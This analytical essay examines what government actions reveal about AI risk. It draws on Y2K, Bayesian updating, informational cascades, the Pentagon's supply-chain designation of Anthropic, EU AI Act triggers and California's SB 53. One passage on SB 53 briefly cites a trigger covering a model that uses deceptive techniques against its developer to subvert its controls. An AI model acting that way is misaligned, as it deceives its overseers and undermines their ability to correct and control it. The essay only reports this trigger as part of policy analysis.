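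The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, led to a long dispute of this kind. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies checked and replaced systems before 1 January 2000. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparation at around $300 billion, while Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, gives a figure as high as $500 billion. The date passed with only minor trouble, and Quiggin recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

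In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the United States had needed to spend about $100 billion on the problem, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced the committee that the threat was real. It reported hundreds of failures, but people had corrected most of them quickly and none had caused serious disruption. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, likewise argued that serious social disruption could have occurred without the progress of the final six months.

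Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been skeptical beforehand, concluded that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence came from places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet computer failures did not noticeably affect Italy, and small businesses and schools that had not prepared also had few problems. Quiggin thought most organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

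Quiggin also argued that useful evidence was available before 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems were exposed to the problem early. The Gartner Group, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35 percent of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system by then, his best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero.

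Defenders of the repairs offered other explanations for the calm abroad. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee, which found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", suggested that countries that started late had learned from those ahead of them and done more in the last two months than observers realized. Some had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Quiggin replied that low dependence on computers could hardly explain Italy's experience. He also asked why Australia shouldn't have copied other countries' solutions if Italy had done so successfully.

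The record of failures is unreliable. Governments and companies had little reason to publicize problems they could fix quietly. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to an international monitoring center, although reliable news services had found some there. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. But failures that people could hide were probably not catastrophic, so underreporting does little to support the worst predictions.

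Quiggin points out that those who recommended repairs could credit them if the new year passed without serious problems, while anyone who had argued for waiting would have risked the blame for a major failure. He found no serious evaluation afterwards of whether the money had been well spent. Australia accounted for its program in a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

The quiet new year could not have influenced the tests of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as elevators, because the tests came before it. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last three months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The tests suggest that the fear of mass failures in everyday equipment was greatly exaggerated, but they don't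 measure the danger to the older accounting and payroll programs where two-digit years were common.

Italy's experience can't settle that question either. It is good evidence that smaller organizations could have done much less. But Italy did make some repairs to its critical systems, so the comparison is weakest for the systems whose failure would have done the most damage.

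## What does a government's action reveal about AI risk?

A government may know things about an AI system that outsiders don't, so its decision to restrict the system is some evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely this government would be to act if the risk were high than if it were low.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is high-risk, and that the government would restrict it with 60 percent probability if it were high-risk and 30 percent if it were low-risk. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be high-risk and 900 low-risk. The government would restrict 60 of the high-risk systems and 270 of the low-risk ones, so about 18 percent of the restricted systems (60 of 330) would be high-risk. Of the 670 unrestricted systems, 40, or about 6 percent, would be high-risk. A restriction should therefore raise the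 outsider's estimate from 10 to about 18 percent, and inaction should lower it to about 6 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after action = odds before × P(D = 1 | high risk) / P(D = 1 | low risk).

A starting probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 2 changes those odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Other beliefs about the government lead to very different conclusions from the same starting point.

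| Type of government | Acts if risk is high | Acts if risk is low | Estimate after action | Estimate after inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | 6% |
| Acts mostly for other reasons | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% | 8% |
| Has good test results | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1% |
| Can rarely act at all | 0.06 | 0.03 | 18% | 9.7% |
| Spares powerful systems it needs | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% | 16% |

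The same restriction can justify a risk estimate of 5 percent or 50 percent, depending on which row is right. To find out from experience, an outsider would need a list of past AI systems whose true risk is now known, and the government's response to each. Compiling that list would require an independent measurement of risk, which the outsider lacks.

### When governments copy each other

Suppose a second government, with the same habits as the one in the example, also restricts the system. If it acted on separate evidence, the odds double again to 4 to 9, and the estimate rises to about 31 percent. If it copied the first government, it would have acted whether the risk was high or low, so the estimate should stay at 18 percent. The estimate should also stay there if both governments relied entirely on the same report.

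If the second government copies the first half the time and otherwise decides for itself, its restriction raises the estimate only from 18 to 21 percent. A decision not to restrict would be more informative, because it could only have come from the government's own judgment, and would lower the estimate from 18 to 11 percent.

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) shows that copying others can be rational even when it leads everyone to the worse option. In its example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first. The second person sees this choice, which cancels out their own tip, so they go by the general odds and also pick A. Everyone else reasons the same way, so all 100 choose A, even though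 the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their basic model, if the first two people make the same choice, the third should do the same, whatever their own information suggests. Later actions then "convey no information about private signals". If each private signal is right 70 percent of the time, their formula implies that the crowd settles on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. If ten governments restricted an AI system in such a cascade, their decisions could reflect the evidence of only two of them.

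Observing others doesn't always have this effect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research since then, notes that observing others can also pool scattered information efficiently. An outsider therefore has to find out how each government reached its decision.

Occasionally a government says that it followed others. On 15 March 2021, Italy's medicines regulator suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine "in line with similar measures adopted by other European countries", according to AIFA's *Precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). The regulator's director general, Nicola Magrini, said that the vaccine was safe and that the decision was political, made because several countries, including Germany and France, had suspended it (Prentis, in *Italian regulator says AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions are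 'political'*). Italy's suspension was therefore not a separate finding of danger. The European Medicines Agency did later find a risk, however, concluding in April 2021 that very rare blood clots should be listed among the vaccine's side effects.

With AI, the evidence of copying is usually weaker. In early 2025, several governments restricted the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Lim (2025), in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, reported that South Korea had blocked it on official devices after Australia and Taiwan did. Italy had restricted it in January. An outsider who treated these as four independent decisions by governments like the one in the example would raise the estimate from 10 to 64 percent.

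The sequence of restrictions alone doesn't show whether South Korea copied the others, since all four governments were reacting to a product that had suddenly become popular. They also weren't all assessing the same risk. Gulf Today's *South Korea ministries police block DeepSeek access on security concerns* (2025) reported that Australia and Taiwan cited security, while the order in Italy came from the data protection authority. A privacy violation and a security threat are both reasons to restrict a chatbot, but finding one doesn't confirm the other.

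*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about governments' public lists of the AI systems they use. The lists resemble one another, and similar ones cluster in time and place. Governments may have copied each other, but they may also have faced similar administrative problems or had only a limited vocabulary for describing AI. The paper therefore treats the clustering as a reason to look for copying rather than as proof of it.

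### Did the risk change, or the threshold?

The timing of a government's policy change sometimes shows whether the risk or the government's threshold for acting changed. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive orders on AI safety on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as the Swiss business school IMD (2026) notes. AI systems were no safer that day than the day before, so the change reflected the new administration's higher threshold. The administration presented deregulation as a matter of national security.

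Trump's public position changed again in the fall of 2026, and the cause is less clear. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

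The shift in Trump's remarks over about seven weeks more likely reflects a change in his perception of the danger, his threshold for acting, or both, than the danger itself going from nothing to something. The condition about China concerns the downside of acting, which is part of the threshold. Clayton's appointment could mean that the president had seen worrying intelligence, but he could equally have wanted to reassure worried voters. None of the four statements imposed a rule on AI companies, so a count of restrictions would have stayed at zero. The statements are much more useful for predicting what the administration might accept next than for estimating the risk.

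The European Union's delay is easier to interpret. Its AI Act sets duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the first of which were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

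Unfinished standards would have been a reason for delay whether the risk was high or low. If they fully explain the postponement, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the estimate in the example should stay at 10 percent. Someone who treated the postponement as ordinary inaction would instead lower it to 6 percent. Industry lobbying may also have played a part, but that too would be a change in the threshold.

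The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An analyst who scores each law as either tightening or loosening control of AI would have to score this amendment as both.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented recent case is the US government's decision to label Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record behind its decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes that record in detail.

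US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The law Hegseth cited defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

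The record contains no new discovery about Claude that would explain the change. The two restrictions had been in place throughout, and the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's entire rationale in a four-page memorandum that day. He wrote that the company's "risk level" had escalated during the contract negotiations, partly because Anthropic had insisted on its terms and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

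Officials also acted in ways that are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A few days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company's chief executive about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

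A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view on 25 September, voting 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a national security risk. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and the judges thought it reasonable to worry that a defense system might "fail to engage". At the hearing in May, one of them had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

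Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the majority cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after deployment.

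On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not decided (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

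On the California court's reading, the government's threshold for acting changed while the risk stayed the same. On the appeals court's reading, there was a real risk that Claude would refuse a military task. People who worry about AI usually fear something close to the opposite, a system that causes harm because nobody can adequately control it. Anthropic had kept the restriction on autonomous weapons because it believed Claude could not yet do that work reliably. An analyst who recorded the designation as a sign of dangerous AI would therefore be counting a dispute over a safety restriction as evidence of danger. Claude's unpredictability doesn't justify the inference either, because the government conceded that other models are also unpredictable, and their makers received no such designation over this dispute.

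The federal response also shows how badly a count can mislead. In the days after Trump's order, at least twelve agencies took steps to cut off Claude, including the Treasury, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The agencies were all carrying out one decision. If an outsider treated their actions as twelve independent decisions, with the probabilities in the first example, the estimate would rise from 10 percent to 99.8 percent.

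At least one published indicator of AI risk includes government actions. IMD's AI Safety Clock, which is meant to show how close the world is to dangerous, uncontrolled AI, draws on regulatory changes as well as technical advances. In March 2026 IMD moved it from 20 to 18 minutes before midnight, citing US deregulation and the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic among its reasons. Weaker regulation can increase future risk, so there is a case for including it. But a count of restrictions would register the same deregulation as a fall in risk, and neither measure is independent evidence about what the US government will do next.

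### When governments know more

The strongest reason to pay attention to governments is that they can have intelligence and test results that outsiders never see. Outsiders can therefore learn from a government's decision, although officials who have read the results learn nothing more from it. In the table above, a restriction by a government with good test results raises the estimate from 10 to 50 percent.

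Governments get this kind of access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use, and Anthropic does not perform or supervise the tests. Anthropic also briefed senior officials at several agencies about a later model, Mythos, before making it available outside the company.

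According to the court record, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. The evaluation was not public, but outsiders can reasonably infer from the approval that the agency looked for security problems and found none serious enough to refuse. The clearance is evidence about the company's trustworthiness as a supplier, but offers little evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous in general.

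The order of events helps distinguish the clearance from the later designation. The vetting came before the clearance, whereas Michael wrote the memorandum three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. An outsider can also check whether the stated danger is specific enough to explain why the government restricted one product but not similar ones. The memorandum warned of possible "backdoors", but nothing in the record described how they would work.

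An outsider can check whether officials act as though they believe the warning. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. That could be a sensible transition away from a supplier it no longer wanted, but it is a long time to keep using a system it expected someone to sabotage. This check is not conclusive by itself, because officials may keep a risky system when removing it immediately would be more dangerous.

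Secrecy limits all of them. Few AI decisions lead to a lawsuit, and judges may defer to the government when one does. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the judges were reluctant to override the Pentagon's national security judgments during an active military conflict. A government can issue the same short statement whether or not it has classified evidence, and an outsider who can't check should choose the two probabilities with that in mind. The assumption that the government must know something is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but not to the 50 percent that a reliable test would justify.

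### What inaction shows

Inaction is informative only if the government could have acted. A slow or divided legislature is like the government in the table that can rarely act, so a year without a law lowers the estimated probability that the risk is high only from 10 to 9.7 percent. If the same legislature did pass a law, the estimate would still rise to 18 percent, because a law is twice as likely if the risk is high.

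Sometimes a government has no power to act. IMD points out that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Regulators can't fine the maker of such a system under the Act, whether the system is safe or dangerous, so the absence of fines shouldn't change an outsider's estimate of the system's risk. Even for systems the Act covers, a country needs an authority that can enforce it, and Finland became the first member state with full enforcement powers only in December 2025.

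Legal disputes have a similar effect. In the same month, Trump signed an executive order that sought to override state AI laws and directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. If a state legislature dropped an AI bill after that, its members might have concluded that the technology was safe, or they might have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. An outsider would learn more if a regulator with the legal power to restrict a system examined it and published a decision not to restrict it.

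## What goes wrong when government action triggers an AI risk assessment?

An AI developer that can't measure a model's danger directly might promise to reassess the model whenever a government takes action against it. The promise is easy to write, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept it. But the timing of the assessment then depends on the government's threshold for acting as well as on the risk, so the assessment may come too late, not at all, or for reasons unrelated to danger. The developer and the government may also wait for each other to act.

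### Late alarms, missed alarms and false alarms

A government needs legal powers, staff and evidence before it can act. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office gained its enforcement powers over the developers of these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. IMD notes that four leading companies had released flagship models within 25 days in November and December 2025. If one of them had waited for the AI Office to act before reassessing its model, people would have been using that model for more than eight months without a new assessment.

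A government may also do nothing for reasons unrelated to whether AI models are safe. In the fall of 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill. IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) attributes such vetoes to fears that strict rules would stifle innovation or drive technology companies out of the state. Newsom approved a different law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. If a developer had promised to reassess its models when California passed a law on advanced AI, the veto would have delayed that reassessment by about a year, however capable the models had become in the meantime.

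Trade policy can set off false alarms. IMD reports that the White House blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips to China but later approved exports of up to 35,000 chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. If any new government restriction on AI triggered a risk assessment, the restrictions in both the United States and China would have done so, although neither contained a finding about a particular model. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which came in a dispute about the limits the company placed on its model's use, would also have triggered an assessment.

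An unnecessary assessment usually does less harm than a missed danger, but it still takes time. Suppose a safety team can carry out four full assessments a year, but six government actions a year meet its rule for starting one, and four of those six are about trade. If the team picks among the six at random, it will spend an average of two-thirds of its assessment time on models that nobody has raised a new safety concern about.

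### How a deadlock forms

These failures get worse if the government is also waiting for the developer. Suppose a developer assesses a model only if the regulator acts against it, and the regulator acts only if an assessment shows that the risk is at or above its threshold. Let A = 1 if the developer carries out an assessment and A = 0 if it doesn't. The two rules are

A = D,

D = 1 if A = 1 and R ≥ c, and D = 0 otherwise.

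We assume that any assessment measures R correctly, and we call a situation stable if neither side's rule requires it to change what it is doing. The possibilities with a threshold of 0.4 are as follows.

| Risk R | No assessment and no action | Assessment and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stable | Not stable, because the assessment gives the regulator no reason to act |
| 0.5 | Stable | Stable |
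| 0.9 | Stable | Stable |

At every level of risk, there is a stable outcome in which the developer doesn't assess and the regulator doesn't act. The regulator has no grounds to act without an assessment, and the developer has no reason to assess if the regulator won't act. Raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 makes a second stable outcome possible, but gives neither side a reason to move toward it. An outsider also can't learn anything about the risk from the regulator's inaction, since the regulator would do nothing whether the risk was high or low.

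Each rule can make sense by itself. A developer may want to save expensive tests for models that worry someone, and a regulator may need evidence to defend a restriction in court. A developer that privately suspects its model is dangerous also has a motive to follow its rule, because an assessment could lead to a restriction.

An outside event, such as a whistleblower's disclosure, a journalist's investigation or an accident, can break the deadlock. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that an outside event leads to an assessment, there is a 60 percent chance that the model will still be unassessed after ten years. If the event is an accident, the assessment comes after the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

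Real regulators often have some evidence of their own. Suppose this one acts without an assessment when the danger is obvious, which in the example means a risk of 0.8 or more. The deadlock then disappears for the most dangerous models but continues for those with a risk between 0.4 and 0.8. The regulator would restrict these models if it saw an assessment, but their danger isn't obvious enough for it to act without one.

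Either side can end the deadlock alone. The developer could assess its models on a fixed schedule, or the regulator could order an assessment without first having to show that a model is dangerous.

### Triggers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it.

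The presumption applies without an official having to form a view about the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company that puts the model on the market (the provider) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations can usually tell in advance that it will cross the threshold, so this trigger can take effect before the model exists. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument.

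Designation, by contrast, depends entirely on the Commission. It may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists what the Commission must take into account, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A designation based on the number of users will normally come after release, because a model has few users before then.

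Both routes lead to the same main duties, which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A large training run triggers these duties unless the provider can show that its model is an exception, while the other route depends on officials deciding to designate the model. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

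Officials still influence the computing-power trigger because they set the threshold and can change it. If the Commission raised it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, many models would lose the presumption without becoming any safer, much as London's call-outs could fall without any change in the number of fires. But for a given threshold, the trigger doesn't depend on how worried officials are about a particular model.

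Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. The explanatory text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls it one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* points out that developers can reduce the computing they need, with little loss of performance, through techniques such as quantization, which uses less precise numbers. The law partly allows for this by including models with high-impact capabilities in the class even if their training stayed below the threshold, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has those capabilities.

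The Act therefore has a partial version of the deadlock. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and nobody has measured what it can do. The presumption doesn't apply, so the company may conclude that it has no duty to carry out the special evaluation that could reveal that the model belongs in the class. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, but only if they are already classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if such an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

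The Commission can break this circle by using any one of three powers. It can designate the model using facts such as its size and number of users, without waiting for the provider to evaluate it. The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider is complying with the Act. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 93 doesn't explicitly require an earlier evaluation.

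The scientific panel makes that less likely because its alerts come from people other than the officials who will act on them. The panel has 60 independent experts (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). It can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or belongs in the systemic-risk class (European Commission's *Article 90*). The Commission still decides what to do after an alert.

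### California's incident triggers

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the law's triggers with those in the AI Act. The SB 53 triggers it describes are events, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rather than decisions by a regulator.

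That avoids the deadlock, but most of the triggers still fire late. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may notice the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Gomez and colleagues found only one SB 53 trigger that works without confirmed harm: a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

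SB 53's thresholds are also very high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both thresholds. The law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up smaller ones.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness. All four kinds of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. That exception is hard for a developer to apply because someone must first work out which legal obligations protect those rights and what would breach each one. If developers wait for a court or regulator to settle this, the duty to report will in practice depend on an official decision, even though it appears to depend on an event.

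The table shows where officials' decisions enter the two laws.

| Trigger | Needs an official's decision about the case? | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU: training above 10²⁵ operations | No, though the provider can contest the result | Notification, evaluation and the other systemic-risk duties |
| EU: designation by the Commission | Yes | The same evaluation and other systemic-risk duties |
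| EU: alert from the scientific panel | No, but officials decide what follows | Possible designation or evaluation |
| EU: serious incident | Usually not | A report by the provider |
| EU: concern raised by an official evaluation | Yes | A possible request to reduce the risk |
| California: critical safety incident | No, as Gomez and colleagues describe the triggers | A report by the developer |

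### Warning shots that succeed by definition

People who worry about AI often expect that a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe, will make others take the danger seriously. A developer might therefore promise to reassess its models after a warning shot instead of after a government decision. Whether this avoids the circularity depends on what counts as a warning shot.

Some definitions of a "warning shot" include the reaction to it. One demanding definition, from online discussions of AI safety, counts an event only if it changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been skeptical or dismissive of the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Suppose there are 50 alarming AI incidents and two of them persuade that many skeptics. Under this definition, only those two are warning shots, so warning shots change minds 100 percent of the time. Counting all 50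 incidents gives a success rate of 4 percent, which is much more useful to a government deciding whether to wait for an incident before it prepares.

Critics object that an event is a warning shot only if people interpret it as one. A skeptic who promises to worry after a warning shot may therefore be promising only to worry once something has worried them. The same near miss can persuade one person that disaster was close and another that the safeguards work.

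It is better to define a warning shot first and then ask whether it led to action, as some analysts now do. They ask whether an event is likely and would come early enough to matter, whether it would be vivid, sudden and surprising, and whether people would blame AI for it. They also ask whether it would turn people against further AI development and whether a workable policy would be ready. Evidence can then contradict the claim that warning shots lead to action. These analysts think it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

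Past cyberattacks show that the political reaction may not match what the attackers achieved. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, but did not reach the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the resulting fuel shortages and panic buying led the White House to get involved. If a risk assessment required a strong political reaction to trigger it, the Colonial Pipeline attack would have triggered one but the attack in Ukraine probably would not have, even though the attackers in Ukraine had gained control of physical equipment.

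### A clock that moves when a law passes

Responses cause a different problem for the AI Safety Clock, IMD's measure of how close the world is to uncontrolled AI. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in 2024 and had reached 20 by September 2025, after a four-minute jump that IMD (2025) called the largest since the clock's launch. It now stands at 18.

IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combines the data with experts' judgments. It tracks how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they work and how much they can do in the physical world, but it also describes regulation as "central" to the assessment. IMD wrote in 2024 that the clock moves away from midnight each time governments put meaningful safeguards in place. California's veto moved it closer to midnight, while the EU's AI Act helped move it back.

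A new law can therefore improve the reading before it makes anyone safer. IMD credited the AI Act in November 2024, 21 months before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems still don't apply. If the clock doesn't move for a year, readers can't tell from the number alone whether AI changed little or rapid technical progress and a large new law canceled each other out.

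This would matter most if a government used the clock to make policy. Suppose technology alone would put the clock at 19 minutes, and a safety law would add three. A legislature wants the law only if the clock is at 20 minutes or less. It passes the law because the clock is at 19, then repeals it when the reading rises to 22. Neither decision is consistent with the reading it produces. The drone insurers faced the same problem. The legislature could avoid it by using a separate reading for technology.

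Counting regulation is still defensible, because a good law can reduce future risk. IMD acknowledges that regulation is only as effective as its implementation, and says it aims to inform people rather than make precise forecasts. One number that combines progress and safeguards may be useful to a general audience, but a government deciding whether it needs a new law should not use a measure that shows less risk as soon as the law passes.

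### Testing the triggers on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of triggers would have caught real events. The triggers were eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, including whether AI caused it, how severe it was, whether it crossed borders and whether the damage was permanent. They applied these criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation to an international response, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and the framework discarded the other three.

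The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that accumulates, as in two other cases. In one, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualized images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. In the other, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

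Neither case reached level 4 ("severe") on the study's five-level scale when each category of harm was scored separately. Gomez and colleagues treated this as a gap in the scale, partly because "regulatory responses clearly treated" the harm as severe. This makes the regulators' response the standard for judging the scale, much as the surgeons' decision to operate was the standard in the shunt study. If regulators then used a scale corrected in this way to decide how to respond, they would partly be relying on their own earlier judgments.

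The criticism of the scale doesn't depend on that argument, however, because the scale has other faults that exist regardless of what regulators did. Gomez and colleagues also point out that its descriptions leave out the main harms in these cases, such as emotional dependence and loss of dignity. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to add these scores together. The full framework still escalated both cases, because one of its criteria groups related incidents and assesses their combined harm.

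Government decisions also affect what the framework covers, because it uses the exclusions in existing regulations and adds none of its own. One of these exempts military systems, so the framework excluded a case in which the Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets, regardless of how much harm the systems had done.

Other problems can affect any trigger. Gomez and colleagues argue that triggers depend on agreed definitions and available data, so a gap in either can hide a danger even when the trigger is well written. Developers can often see a hazard before anyone else but have the least incentive to report it. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. A trigger that requires a distinct event will never fire for these harms, while one that requires only the presence of harm will fire constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity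 of such harms.

The study used only ten incidents, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. It is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how often they would matter.

### What a government trigger is good for

A government's action still has advantages as a trigger because it is public, dated and hard for a developer to deny. A developer that relies only on its own tests can decide that a worrying result was a mistake, or change the test, but it has much less room to argue about whether the Commission has designated its model.

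That makes government action a useful backstop, provided it isn't the only trigger. Suppose a developer promises to reassess each model every six months and also whenever a government restricts it. The government can no longer delay an assessment by doing nothing, and if it has secret intelligence, it can bring the assessment forward by restricting the model. A restriction based on trade policy may cause unnecessary work, but it can't create a deadlock. The AI Act uses designation partly in this way. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission should be able to designate a model if the provider failed to notify the Commission or if the relevant facts had not been known before.

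If the government discloses the test results behind a restriction, the developer must still avoid counting them twice, once directly and again through the restriction.

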